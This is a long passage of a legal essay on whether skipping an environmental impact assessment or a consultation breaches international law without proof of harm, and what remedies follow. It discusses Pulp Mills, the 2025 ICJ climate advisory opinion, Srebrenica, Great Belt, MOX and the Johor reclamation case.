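Experts for both sides also agreed that Nicaragua had since reduced the danger by scaling back its dredging. Dugard objected that the Court judged the smaller programme that existed in 2015, when it should have judged the one Nicaragua planned in 2006.

The example supports Dugard's warning better than his solution. The Court treated assessment as a specific duty in both halves of the judgment, and by Dugard's own account it still got one half wrong. Donoghue's duty of care also applies at the planning stage and can be breached without causing damage. A court can probably avoid hindsight under either approach, as long as it measures the risk as it stood when the state made its decision. But an independent duty makes the judge's task simpler, because the judge asks whether there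 was a risk and whether the state assessed it, and the state can't reply that it was careful in other ways.

### A skipped procedure as evidence

The *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* in *Pulp Mills* made a more modest argument. The judges observed that substantive principles such as equitable use and sustainable development are very elastic and often conflict, so a court can find it hard to tell directly whether a state has complied with them. Whether the state followed the procedure is then an "essential indicator" of compliance. The judges argued that a court should not easily accept that a procedural breach made no difference, though they did not claim that such a breach always proves a substantive one. They suggested that if Uruguay had followed the treaty, the mill might have gone to a more suitable site.

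This fits their main complaint, that the Court had ruled on scientific questions, such as the causes of an algal bloom, without appointing experts. Its Statute allowed it to appoint them, and it had sent naval experts to the Albanian coast in *Corfu Channel*. Judges need help to evaluate river chemistry, but they can establish for themselves who sent which document to whom and when, so it makes sense for them to give that record some weight.

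Judge ad hoc Vinuesa came closest to Argentina's argument. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, he relied on Article 27 of the river treaty, which makes each state's right to use the water subject to the procedure whenever the use may affect the river. A state that skips the procedure has not met that condition, and Vinuesa considered this a substantive breach. He took the same view of Article 1, which sets out the treaty's purpose of managing the river through joint machinery.

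Article 27 is a good reply to the Court's remark that nothing in the treaty automatically turned a procedural breach into a substantive one. But the article may only repeat that the procedure is compulsory. The argument also has little use outside this treaty, because the customary duty to prevent harm has no such clause.

Vinuesa's points about evidence apply more widely. Argentina could not take samples at the mill or on the Uruguayan side of the river, and the procedure Uruguay skipped would have supplied some of the information Argentina later lacked in court. Vinuesa concluded that Uruguay should have had to produce the missing evidence, though he did not think a procedural breach always reverses the burden of proof.

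He also attacked the comparison of four sites that the Court had accepted. It filled about a page of a study from September 2006, more than a year and a half after Uruguay authorised the mill. Its reasons for rejecting the other sites included nearby tourist areas and "high end" housing, and it contained no sign that anyone had done an impact assessment for those sites. This makes it harder to be confident that proper talks would have left the mill where it was.

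Vinuesa still reached the same overall conclusion on reparation as the majority, though for different reasons. A judge can therefore find that skipping a procedure broke substantive rules without ordering the state to dismantle a mill.

### The unassessed road and the chemical works

The views differ most when the road harms nobody. On the Court's reasoning in 2015, the state has broken only its duty to assess. Dugard would agree, though he would insist on measuring the risk at the planning stage. He treats the duty to assess as independent, so breaking it does not by itself break the wider duty to prevent harm. Donoghue would say the state has broken the wider duty too, unless it can somehow show that it took enough care without an assessment. Al-Khasawneh and Simma would treat the missing assessment as a reason to suspect that the state had neglected other precautions, such as drainage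 or the choice of route.

A claimant can therefore allege a narrow breach that is easy to prove under Dugard's view, or a wider one that is easier to contest under Donoghue's. Under Brunnée's position, a claimant can consistently allege both, since one omission can break two rules.

The choice of view also affects what counts as a precedent. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, a study of the law on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, Sulyok (2025) wrote that no judgment had yet found a breach of the prevention duty without material harm. That is correct if the duty to assess is separate from the prevention duty, but if Donoghue is right that it is part of it, the road judgment found such a breach.

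There is less disagreement about whether the chemical works case involves a breach. A careless assessment fails the standard of due diligence on every view, and the poisoned water is material damage. What the downstream state must prove depends on whether the duties are separate. If they are, it has to show a substantive failure as well as the poor assessment, for example that the government never had the tanks inspected. For Donoghue, the poor assessment and the missing inspections are part of one failure to take care. On either approach, the downstream state must also show that the failure caused its loss, which may be difficult because a careful assessment might have missed the faulty tank too.

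### What the 2025 climate opinion changes

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) is advisory, so it does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties. But the judges agreed unanimously on its formal conclusions, and the Court used it to clarify several points the road judgment had left unclear.

The Court held in paragraph 274 that the duty to prevent applies where no harm has yet occurred but a risk of significant harm exists. In paragraph 433 it added that a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". Damage and its causal link to the wrongful act matter when a court decides on reparation. In paragraph 444 the Court listed failure to conduct impact assessments, alongside failure to regulate emissions with due diligence, as an example of a wrongful act under customary law.

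These passages are hard to reconcile with the Court's 2015 inference that there was no substantive breach because no harm had been proven. A state that takes inadequate measures against a serious risk can now be in breach even if no harm results. Under this reasoning, a government could complain about another country's AI training run before any harm occurred, provided that the duty covers such runs.

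The Court also reworded the duty to notify and consult. Under paragraph 299 of the opinion, the duty exists where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to consult to decide on the right precautions. The Court cited its 2015 judgment for this and did not announce a change. But under the new wording, the duty no longer depends on a completed assessment, so a state in Costa Rica's position probably could not avoid the duty by skipping the assessment.

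The opinion partly supports both Donoghue and Dugard on the source of the duty to assess. The Court again quoted its statement from *Pulp Mills* that a state that has not done an assessment has not exercised due diligence. It also described the impact assessment for cross-border industrial projects as one instance of a more general rule that states must assess environmental risks.

In one sentence at the end of paragraph 429, however, the Court described the wrongful act as actions or omissions "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations. This seems to make harm a condition. The Court was most likely following the question from the UN General Assembly, which had asked about the legal consequences for states that "have caused significant harm". Paragraph 433 deserves more weight because it addresses the general rule directly. Still, the Court was writing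 about a climate that emissions have already damaged, and it did not have to apply the rule to a harmless project.

### Whether the separation survives

Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, writes that the Court "seems intent on overcoming" its earlier separation of procedure from substance. She relies mainly on the opening of paragraph 289 of the opinion, where the Court held that the general duty to prevent harm has both substantive and procedural elements and that states fulfil their duty of due diligence through both. She concludes that a state's failure to assess a risk could itself violate the duty to prevent harm.

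That conclusion is sound, but the International Court of Justice still separates procedural obligations from substantive ones. In the next sentence of paragraph 289, which begins with "However", the Court quotes paragraph 79 of *Pulp Mills* with approval, including the words about answering for the obligations separately. In paragraph 295 it called procedural obligations "distinct" from the obligation to take substantive measures. Brunnée cites both paragraphs without discussing these words.

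Her reading combines two questions that are easier to answer separately. The Court has now said that a state can break the duty to prevent harm without causing any. But it still appears not to treat a skipped procedural step as also breaking the obligation to take adequate measures against the danger, or at least not automatically. A state that assesses nothing has failed in one element of prevention, but a court must decide separately whether its safety measures were adequate.

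*Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (2026), a law student's post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, proposes a compromise. It accepts that procedural and substantive duties are generally separate, but argues that the separation no longer holds once a state has failed to take appropriate action to protect the climate, which the Court treated in paragraph 427 as a possible wrongful act. On this view, a failure to consult other states then becomes part of the substantive breach. But such a state is already in substantive breach, whether or not it consulted anyone, so the missing consultation is useful mainly as evidence, much as Al-Khasawneh and Simma proposed.

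Brunnée's view has some support from the Institute of International Law, a private association of leading international lawyers. Five weeks after the opinion, the Institute adopted a resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). Article 2 requires states to prevent harm "in accordance with the substantive and procedural obligations" that follow, so it makes assessment, notice and consultation part of the obligation of prevention. States must assess an activity before they permit it if there are plausible indications of harm, and they must notify others whenever they become aware of a risk, even without an assessment.

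The resolution is not strong independent evidence, though. It does not bind states, it covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and Brunnée was one of its two rapporteurs. It also leaves open whether a state can breach these obligations without causing harm.

The opinion therefore weakens the reasoning in the road case more than that in *Pulp Mills*. If Nicaragua sued today, it could argue that Costa Rica had taken too little care with the slopes above the river, and the road's 2 per cent share of the sediment would no longer fully answer that claim. Argentina would gain less, because Uruguay, even if it were separately responsible for failing to notify Argentina, could still reply that the mill broke no substantive obligation and that Argentina had no veto.

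## Which remedies require proof of damage

The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion makes it easier for a state to establish a breach without proving harm, but some remedies still require proof of damage. The Court wrote in paragraph 445 that the duties to stop a wrongful act and not to repeat it apply whether or not the act did harm. The responsible state must also still perform the obligation it breached. Reparation, however, "implies the existence of damage" (paragraph 449), and the injured state must prove that damage and show that the wrongful act caused it.

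A neighbour that has suffered no damage can therefore still ask for an end to a continuing breach, performance of the skipped duty, and a promise not to repeat the breach. The first two are most useful before construction begins. The promise can be useful at any time, but the Court grants it only in special circumstances.

Argentina had a fair case that such circumstances existed, which Vinuesa set out. Uruguay had already repeated its breach, with the ENCE mill and then with Orion and its port, and it was considering proposals for more mills in the area. Its foreign minister had told the Uruguayan Senate in November 2003 that referring a mill to the river commission would mean renouncing powers, which the government did not intend to do. Vinuesa still joined the other judges in refusing the request, because he thought a separate order was redundant after the Court had reminded both states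 of their duty to let the commission do its work. His view seems too generous to Uruguay, because the reminder dealt mostly with monitoring a mill that was already running, and Argentina wanted notice before the next one.

### Restitution and compensation

A claimant seeking restitution must point to something that the breach changed. The Court's examples in the climate opinion, rebuilding damaged infrastructure and restoring ecosystems, both presuppose physical damage. But Argentina had asked for the earlier situation to be restored "on the ground and in legal terms", and restoring the legal situation need not involve demolition. A court could require the state to withdraw the permit, complete the procedure and decide again. The International Court of Justice has ordered a similar remedy, a review of convictions, where American police had not told foreign prisoners of their right to consular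 help.

A fresh decision would give the injured state only the hearing it lost, so it avoids the objection that demolition overcompensates. It also may not require proof of damage. The International Court of Justice wrote in paragraph 447 that cessation may require a state to revoke administrative measures that are themselves wrongful. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, suggests that a state might have to cancel oil and gas licences on this basis. A permit issued in breach of a standstill looks similar, although in *Pulp Mills* the Court treated that breach as over once the period for talks had ended.

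The International Court of Justice required proof of damage for compensation in its 2018 judgment on Nicaragua's channels in Costa Rica's wetland. For each item, Costa Rica had to show the damage and then "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and that damage. The Court fixed a sum only after both steps, and the sum could not be punitive. Costa Rica recovered part of the cost of flights to monitor the area, but nothing for equipping and running two new police stations, because their purpose was not to monitor Nicaragua's activities.

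The Court requires less proof of the amount of a loss than of its cause. In the same judgment, it quoted the *Trail Smelter* tribunal's view that it would pervert justice to deny all relief because the damages could not be calculated with certainty. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, about 2.5 per cent of what Foster says the Congo had sought. She thinks a climate claimant might also receive a rough overall sum if it proves a core causal link.

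The monitoring flights suggest a modest claim that a state could make for a procedural breach alone. A neighbour that receives no impact assessment may have to pay for its own studies. That expense is a documented material loss caused by the breach, even if the river turns out to be clean. Argentina ran its own surveillance programme on the River Uruguay, but the compensation claim the Court rejected was for tourism and agriculture. The analogy is imperfect, because Costa Rica was monitoring unlawful activities on its own territory. The Court also refused to compensate Costa Rica for its officials' regular salaries, and Argentina would presumably have monitored a large pulp mill anyway, so it could have claimed only the extra cost of working without Uruguay's data.

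### Whether the project would have been different

In the *Factory at Chorzów* case of 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that reparation should re-establish the situation that would "in all probability" have existed without the wrongful act. If a factory has poisoned a river, a court can apply this test by asking what the river would have been like without the poison. The test is harder to apply when a government has skipped an assessment, because the court must decide what the assessment would have found and how talks that never took place would have ended.

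In the case of the chemical works whose tank burst after a careless assessment, the downstream state has to show that a careful study would have identified the tank as a danger, that the upstream government would then have required a second wall or another site, and that this would have kept the poison out of the water. The second point is the hardest to prove because the downstream state had no veto. The upstream government could lawfully have read the study, listened to its neighbour and still approved the same plant.

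But a court should not let the government rely too heavily on that freedom. A government that insists it would have ignored every objection comes close to admitting that it would have broken its duty to consult in good faith.

In *Pulp Mills*, Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought that proper talks could have led to a more suitable site, and Vinuesa explained how. If Argentina and the river commission had received the plans in time, they could have studied the riverbed and the flow at Fray Bentos, and they might have found that the water there diluted the mill's discharges poorly. Later events give the idea some support. Botnia had rejected Paso de los Toros as a site because it had too little water, but in 2023 UPM, the Finnish company that had taken over Botnia's Orion mill, opened an even larger one near that town. Conditions may have been different in 2005, though. Argentina would also have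 needed to show that the other site would *probably* have been chosen and that the move would have avoided some harm.

Al-Khasawneh and Simma also objected to the Court's retrospective approach. They read the river treaty as giving the Court a role before a project goes ahead, when the two states disagree about its risks. They thought the Court should have assessed those risks and given weight to the procedure meant to reduce them. They wrote that the Court's approach instead implied that a procedural breach "would not matter very much" so long as nobody proved a substantive one.

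A court ruling on past harm could still make the state that created the uncertainty bear some of it. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2018 that it may apply the burden of proof flexibly where the respondent is better placed to establish the facts. It went further in the Congo's case against Uganda, where it required Uganda to prove that its failures had not caused a particular injury in Ituri, a district Uganda had occupied. But an occupying power has unusually extensive duties, and a government that merely licensed a factory could argue that the precedent does not apply to it. In paragraph 435 of its climate opinion, the court held that a court cannot presume causation, but in the next paragraph it repeated that the required causal link may vary with the rule the state broke.

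### Compensation refused after Srebrenica

In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the International Court of Justice applied the causal test to a failure of prevention. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. The Court held that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had broken its duty to prevent it, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and did not use it. To establish that breach, Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbian pressure would have prevented the genocide.

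In paragraph 462 the Court held that compensation required a causal link, which would exist only if the Court could conclude with sufficient certainty that the genocide would in fact have been averted had Serbia complied. Serbia had significant means of influence, but nobody had shown that they would have been enough. The Court therefore refused compensation and gave Bosnia a declaration as satisfaction. An article abstract in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database* says the Court "contented itself" with this.

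Bosnia and Argentina received the same remedy for different reasons. Argentina could not prove harm, while Bosnia had suffered immense harm but could not prove that Serbia's omission had caused it. This is a problem for any duty of due diligence. States accept a duty to make an effort because they can't guarantee the outcome, and the same uncertainty then protects them from paying compensation when they make no effort.

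It is harder for a state that licenses a dangerous project to deny causation than it was for Serbia, because the state can refuse the permit or attach conditions to it, whereas Serbia would have had to persuade an army across a border. The causal link may be fairly easy to prove if the state failed to take an obvious safety measure. But if it only failed to assess or consult, the claimant still has to show that the assessment or consultation would have led to the measure.

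### The value of a lost chance

Some national courts deal with this problem by compensating the lost chance itself. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English theatre manager ran a contest in which 50 finalists competed for 12 acting engagements. He failed to give one finalist a proper opportunity to attend her interview. She couldn't prove she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100 for the chance she lost.

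The same method would suit a skipped consultation. Suppose the poisoned water cost the downstream state $100 million, and there was a 30 per cent chance that proper talks would have led to a second wall that held. A court that values the lost chance would award $30 million, while one that requires proof that the breach probably caused the damage would award nothing. The percentage would be rough, but the Court already accepts rough figures when it values damage.

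The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment is a serious obstacle to compensation for a lost chance. Serbia had arguably deprived the victims of some chance of rescue, but the Court did not award a fraction of their losses for it. The award to the Congo does not really help, because a rough overall sum addresses uncertainty about the amount of damage, and the claimant must still show that the breach caused some damage.

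The method would not have helped Argentina either, on the evidence it had. The value of a lost chance depends on the loss that the chance might have avoided, so a 30 per cent chance of avoiding a loss is worth nothing if no loss is proven. Argentina could have argued that the opportunity to influence the project was valuable in itself, whatever happened to the river. That reasonably describes what it lost, but it is hard to put a market price on being heard. The injury then looks like the kind for which the law provides satisfaction.

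### Satisfaction without material damage

Argentina and Nicaragua both received satisfaction without proving material damage. This is hard to explain if satisfaction is a form of reparation and reparation requires damage.

"Damage" here is best read as including legal injury. The International Court of Justice used the word that way in 2018, when it wrote of Costa Rica's "non-material damage". If Uruguay's failure to notify Argentina was damage in this sense, proving the breach also proved the damage. On this reading, paragraph 449 of the climate opinion creates no difficulty, but it also has little effect where a claimant asks only for satisfaction. Proof of loss matters for compensation and for most restitution.

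Whether a declaration counts as reparation affects what a claimant can ask for next. Someone could object that it does not, because every judgment in a claimant's favour contains a finding of breach, so calling the finding "satisfaction" gives the claimant nothing extra. But if satisfaction repairs a real injury, a state can argue that a bare finding does not repair enough in its own case. In paragraph 455, the International Court of Justice lists forms of satisfaction that include expressions of regret, formal apologies and public acknowledgments, none of which depends on material loss. Foster notes that Judge Bhandari would have added symbolic payments. Argentina's four requests in *Pulp Mills* did not include an apology, so the Court never had to explain why Argentina should not have one.

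### States that have suffered no injury

In paragraph 440 of its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice classed states' duties to protect the climate system, including the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, as obligations *erga omnes*.

Under paragraph 443, an uninjured state cannot seek reparation for itself, but it can ask the responsible state for cessation, guarantees of non-repetition, and reparation to the injured state or the beneficiaries of the obligation. The Court's wording clearly includes reparation to others, though some commentary mentions only cessation and guarantees. A claim for such reparation could help a small island state that has suffered the damage but can't afford a lawsuit, or that depends on the polluter for trade or aid.

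An uninjured state that seeks compensation on another's behalf must still prove that the breach caused somebody damage. If a skipped assessment has harmed nobody, the uninjured state can seek a declaration and other remedies that do not depend on harm.

### What a declaration is worth

Foster writes that a particularly cautious reader of the climate opinion might expect a claimant to obtain a declaration, a single approximate sum in compensation, or both. On that reading, a claimant who proves a procedural breach but no loss could expect only a declaration.

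A declaration of breach does not reimburse the state that wins it. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, each side bears its own costs unless the Court decides otherwise, and Argentina litigated for almost four years. The judgment also helped Uruguay and the mill's owners. Uruguay had asked the Court to confirm its right to keep operating the mill, and the Court answered that the request had no practical significance because Argentina's substantive claims and its demand for dismantling had failed.

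Any harm to Uruguay's reputation is hard to detect, at least among investors. Foreign companies have opened two more large pulp mills there since the judgment. Governments may have taken the finding more seriously, but a claimant could not count on that.

The legal effects are more solid. The ruling binds both states, so Uruguay can't argue again that information from a company replaces its own duty to notify. If Uruguay repeated the breach, Argentina would have a much stronger claim to guarantees of non-repetition, because the Court refused them on the assumption that a state respects a finding against it. Other states can also use the Court's reasoning. Its statement in *Pulp Mills* that general international law may require an impact assessment helped Nicaragua win its finding against Costa Rica five years later.

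A declaration may also help to restart negotiations, though the Chagos dispute shows that it can achieve little on the point decided. The United Kingdom detached the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritius became independent, and promised to preserve Mauritian fishing rights and to return the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. In April 2010 it declared a marine protected area around them. On 18 March 2015 an arbitral tribunal under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea held that the United Kingdom had broken the convention, because it had not properly consulted Mauritius or given due regard to its rights. The tribunal took no view on whether the protected area was a good environmental measure. It declared the breach and observed that the two states could now hold the negotiations that should have come first.

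The United Kingdom kept the protected area in place, but Mauritius made more progress on sovereignty. The International Court of Justice advised in 2019 that the United Kingdom should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible, and in May 2025 the two governments signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty while keeping the military base on Diego Garcia under British control. The 2015 award probably strengthened Mauritius's negotiating position, but it is hard to credit the treaty to a ruling about consultation, because the later advisory opinion and years of diplomatic pressure addressed sovereignty directly.

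Argentina got a quicker and more practical result after *Pulp Mills*. The two presidents agreed on joint monitoring of the mill in July 2010, three months after the judgment, and their governments settled the details that November. Scientists from both countries could now take samples at the mill, which Argentina had been unable to do while preparing its case. Pressure for a deal also came from Argentine protesters, who had blocked a bridge between the two countries for more than three years and lifted the blockade only in June 2010.

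After the agreement, the two countries still disagreed about who decides. In October 2013 Uruguay allowed the mill to increase its output over Argentina's objections, and Argentina threatened to go back to the Court.

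## Stopping a project before harm occurs

A neighbouring state that cannot prove damage still has a right to the procedure, and that right is most useful before construction begins. In *Pulp Mills*, it gave Argentina something close to a temporary veto, because Uruguay could neither build the mill nor authorise a company to build it until the river treaty's procedure had ended. Argentina lost that protection when the talks failed. Three months later it sued and asked for an interim order to halt the work, which the International Court of Justice refused.

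### The standstill

The International Court of Justice found that the treaty requires a state to wait while the two governments negotiate, although, as Uruguay pointed out, it has no express term to that effect (paragraphs 143 to 149). Article 9 lets a state authorise or carry out its works if the neighbour does not object or does not reply within 180 days. The Court inferred that the state may not authorise them or carry them out while the procedure is still running. It added that talks have no purpose if one side can go ahead before they end.

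Uruguay admitted laying the mill's foundations during the talks, but argued that preparatory work was allowed because the negotiators could still reach any outcome. The Court held that this work was an integral part of building the mill. That seems right, since foundations fix the mill's site, which was one of the things in dispute.

The standstill rests partly on this treaty and partly on general law. The Court wrote that the treaty was in keeping with international law, which requires states to perform treaties in good faith and to conduct negotiations so that they are meaningful. Uruguay accepted that international law requires a state to hold off while it negotiates. But good faith governs how states carry out existing obligations. The Court said in 1988, in a passage it cited again in *Pulp Mills*, that good faith does not create obligations by itself. A state therefore has a duty to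 wait only if it has a duty to consult. On the Court's 2015 reasoning, Costa Rica had no duty to consult, so it had no duty to wait for talks.

The International Law Commission's Prevention Articles go further. They allow six months for a reply, and Article 11 also covers a state that gave no notice. If its neighbour has reasonable grounds for concern and obtains consultations, the state must reduce the risk where feasible during the talks and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Customary law probably does not yet require this much. The general idea that a state should not build while it negotiates probably applies beyond the River Uruguay, but the fixed deadlines and the clear ban on permits came from that river's treaty.

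The deadlines also limited Argentina's protection. Argentina argued that making the project wait for a ruling would not give it a veto, because the Court would decide. Uruguay answered that this would let one neighbour block a project essential to the other's development. The Court agreed with Uruguay. Article 9 forbids construction only while the procedure is running, and Article 12 allows but does not oblige a party to go to court after talks fail. The treaty also gives the Court power to settle legal disputes, but not to license pulp mills.

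The treaty's three periods add up to a standstill of at most 390 days, unless the commission extends the time for a reply. Uruguay skipped the early stages, but the Court still treated the standstill as over when the talks failed on 3 February 2006, almost ten months after the first construction permit. Uruguay's breach gave it that head start, so a pause of similar length would have been a fitting response, but Argentina asked for a much longer one.

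### The request to halt the mill

A state that needs more time can ask for provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. The Court must first be satisfied that it appears to have jurisdiction. It then applies three main tests:

- The rights the claimant wants to protect must be plausible.
- There must be a risk of irreparable prejudice to them, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right.
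- The matter must be urgent, so that the prejudice could occur before the final decision.

The plausibility test is the newest of the three. Denmark argued for a similar test in 1991 and Uruguay in 2006, but the Court did not adopt it until 2009, in a case between Belgium and Senegal. Argentina would easily have met this test, since the treaty plainly gave it a right to notice, but it failed the other two.

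Argentina filed its request on 4 May 2006, together with its claim, asking that Uruguay suspend the permits for both mills and stop the building work until judgment. It argued that this was feasible, since construction was at an early stage and Uruguay's president had asked both companies to pause in March. One of them, ENCE, had suspended work for 90 days. Without an order, Argentina said, its right to the procedure would become "purely theoretical", because it could not be consulted about whether to build mills that already existed. Uruguay replied that a halt would probably endanger both projects, which it expected to add 2 per cent to its gross domestic product.

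On 13 July 2006 the International Court of Justice refused, by fourteen votes to one, to order Uruguay to suspend construction of the mills. Only Vinuesa dissented; Al-Khasawneh and Simma, who later criticised the final judgment, voted with the majority. The Court was not convinced that it would be unable to remedy a breach of procedural rights at the end of the case. It also saw no evidence that building or running the mills would do irreparable damage to the environment, and the first mill was not due to start operating until August 2007. But it warned that Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks relating to any finding on the merits". It added that the construction could not create a fait accompli, because a court might still order a state to modify or dismantle the works.

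| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2005 | Uruguay permits the first construction work on the Orion mill |
| 3 February 2006 | The talks fail and the standstill ends |
| 4 May 2006 | Argentina sues and asks for a halt |
| 13 July 2006 | The Court refuses the halt |
| 9 November 2007 | The mill starts up |
| 20 April 2010 | The Court gives judgment and refuses to order dismantling |

The mill took about 31 months from the first construction permit to start-up, and the case took nearly 48.

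Together, the refusals of 2006 and 2010 left Argentina's procedural right with very little protection. The Court declined to protect the right in 2006 because it could remedy a breach later, and the later remedy was a declaration. The two refusals do not strictly contradict each other, because in 2006 the Court had only left dismantling open as a risk that depended on its later findings. But if the Court had said in 2006 that dismantling would require a breach of substantive obligations, Argentina could have answered that it was about to lose its right to prior consultation for good, which is a fair description of irreparable prejudice.

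Uruguay could reasonably reply that, on the Court's 2010 reading, the standstill had already ended when Argentina sued, so an order could not have preserved it. In 2006, the Court had left open whether the standstill had ended. Argentina might have done better to sue over the missing notice in 2005, while Uruguay was still barred from building. But under the treaty, only disputes that direct negotiations cannot settle go to the Court, and Uruguay would have said that the talks were still going on.

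### The bridge over the Great Belt

The Court took its warning about dismantling from an earlier International Court of Justice case, *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991), in which Finland objected to Denmark's plan to bridge the main channel of a strait leading out of the Baltic. The bridge would have a clearance of 65 metres, which was too low for drill ships and oil rigs that Finnish yards built.

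The Court unanimously refused to halt the work. Denmark had assured the Court that nothing would physically block the channel before the end of 1994, and the Court expected to decide the case by then. The Court said an order might have been justified if Denmark had planned to block the channel sooner. Denmark also argued that Finland could at most win damages, because changing the bridge would be excessively onerous. The Court would not accept this in advance. It held that nothing Denmark built during the case could improve its legal position, and left Denmark to decide whether to delay or modify the project.

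The Court never had to carry out that threat, because the two governments settled in September 1992. Denmark paid Finland 90 million kroner, and the bridge opened in 1998 with the clearance Denmark had planned. The payment suggests that even an uncertain risk of demolition gives the complaining state some leverage. A state with only a procedural complaint has probably had less leverage since 2010, because the Court has shown that it will not readily order demolition for such a breach.

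Great Belt also shows a weakness in the 2006 order. In 1991 the Court defined urgency as whether the harmful act was likely to occur before its final decision, and it cited that passage in 2006. Under that test, it should have compared the mills' start-up date with the likely date of judgment. Instead, it called the threat of pollution "not imminent" because the mills would not start for more than a year. Argentina had correctly said that the mills would be running well before judgment, and operation began almost two and a half years before it. The result could still stand, since Argentina had also failed to show that the pollution would be irreparable.

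### Cooperation orders in place of a halt

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, has responded to similar requests by ordering states to carry out the procedure. The tribunal hears disputes under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. When two states are going to arbitration under that convention, it can order provisional measures in urgent cases before the arbitrators are in place.

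Ireland used this power against a plant at Sellafield, on the English side of the Irish Sea, that was to make nuclear fuel from mixed oxides of plutonium and uranium (MOX). Britain authorised the plant on 3 October 2001. Ireland's complaints, set out in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), were largely procedural. Ireland said Britain's 1993 environmental statement was inadequate, and that Britain had authorised the plant while the two states were still in proceedings over Ireland's access to information. It asked the tribunal to suspend the authorisation immediately.

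On 3 December the tribunal refused to order the measures Ireland had requested. Although the plant was due to open on 20 December, the tribunal found that the situation was not urgent enough to require them in the short time before the arbitrators took over, according to a trade press report, edie's *Ireland fails in attempt to prevent Sellafield MOX plant opening*. It instead ordered the two states to consult at once, exchange further information, monitor the risks to the Irish Sea and devise measures against pollution as appropriate (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, 2001).

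The arbitration that followed produced no ruling on any of Ireland's complaints. The arbitrators held a hearing in June 2003 but thought it inappropriate to continue while the dispute might belong before the European Court of Justice, according to a statement recorded by Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2006). That court ruled in May 2006 that Ireland should not have taken the dispute to arbitration. Ireland withdrew its claim in February 2007, and the arbitrators closed the case in June 2008, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case* (2008) records. *The Epilogue in the MOX Plant Dispute* (2011) criticizes the outcome for leaving unresolved whether the United Kingdom had violated the convention. The plant operated until 2011, when its owner decided to close it for commercial reasons.

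Malaysia got much more from a similar order two years later. Singapore was reclaiming land in the Straits of Johor, which separate the two countries, and Malaysia complained that Singapore had not consulted it. In September 2003 Malaysia asked the tribunal to stop the work. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (2003) did not order a halt, but found that the reclamation might harm the marine environment and that "prudence and caution" required the two states to exchange information and assess the effects.

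The tribunal's order of 8 October 2003 was more specific than the one in the MOX case:

- The two states had to appoint a group of independent experts, who would study the effects within a year and propose ways of dealing with any harm.
- The experts had to report early on Area D, a section off the island of Pulau Tekong where infilling was under way.
- The states had to consult on temporary measures there, including a suspension if necessary, so that the infilling would not prevent Singapore from keeping promises it had made to the tribunal.
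- Singapore was not to reclaim land in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment.

The experts finished in November 2004, and both governments accepted their recommendations. They signed a settlement on 26 April 2005, less than 22 months after Malaysia began the arbitration, and the arbitrators adopted it as a binding award (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor*, 2005). Singapore agreed to redesign the shoreline of Area D by cutting a "bite" out of it, which would widen the channel and slow the current. It paid 300,000 Singapore dollars to protect a Malaysian jetty from erosion and 374,400 Malaysian ringgit for losses to fishermen, enough for 72 of them at the agreed rate of 5,200 ringgit each. The two states also agreed to monitor water quality and ecology in the straits.

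These concessions were modest. Singapore's agent, Tommy Koh, explained in the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Press Conference by Professor Tommy Koh* (2005) that a "nose" added elsewhere would make up for the land lost to the bite, and that the reclamation would continue. A US embassy cable published by Scoop reports that the experts had found no major environmental effects. The tribunal also deserves only part of the credit, because Singapore had already agreed to a joint study in August, according to the ministry's *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal*.

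Even so, Malaysia got the project changed without proving a breach or any damage, while Argentina got no change to the mill despite proving a breach. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Singapore's shoreline was unfinished, so the experts could still redraw it, whereas the MOX plant was already built and Ireland was objecting to its operation. Malaysia also had a study with a deadline and experts whom both sides had chosen, so the two governments could negotiate from the same facts.

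The International Court of Justice could have done something similar in 2006, since its rules allow it to order measures that neither side requested. A one-year study would have ended in July 2007, four months before the mill started up and perhaps early enough to change its waste-water treatment. Besides the halt, Argentina had asked for an order to cooperate. The Court refused that too, noting Uruguay's promise to comply with the treaty and its offer of joint monitoring.

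Interim orders are at least fast. The two rulings by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea came 24 and 33 days after the request, and the International Court of Justice took 67 days in *Great Belt* and 70 in *Pulp Mills*. That is fast enough for a dispute over a mill or a coastline, but an AI training run that lasts only weeks could finish before the court rules.

### When a skipped assessment stops being a breach

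Once a project is running, a state can obtain an order of cessation only if the breach is continuing. The International Court of Justice refused such an order to both Argentina and Nicaragua. It refused Argentina's request, in *Pulp Mills*, because it considered the breaches over.

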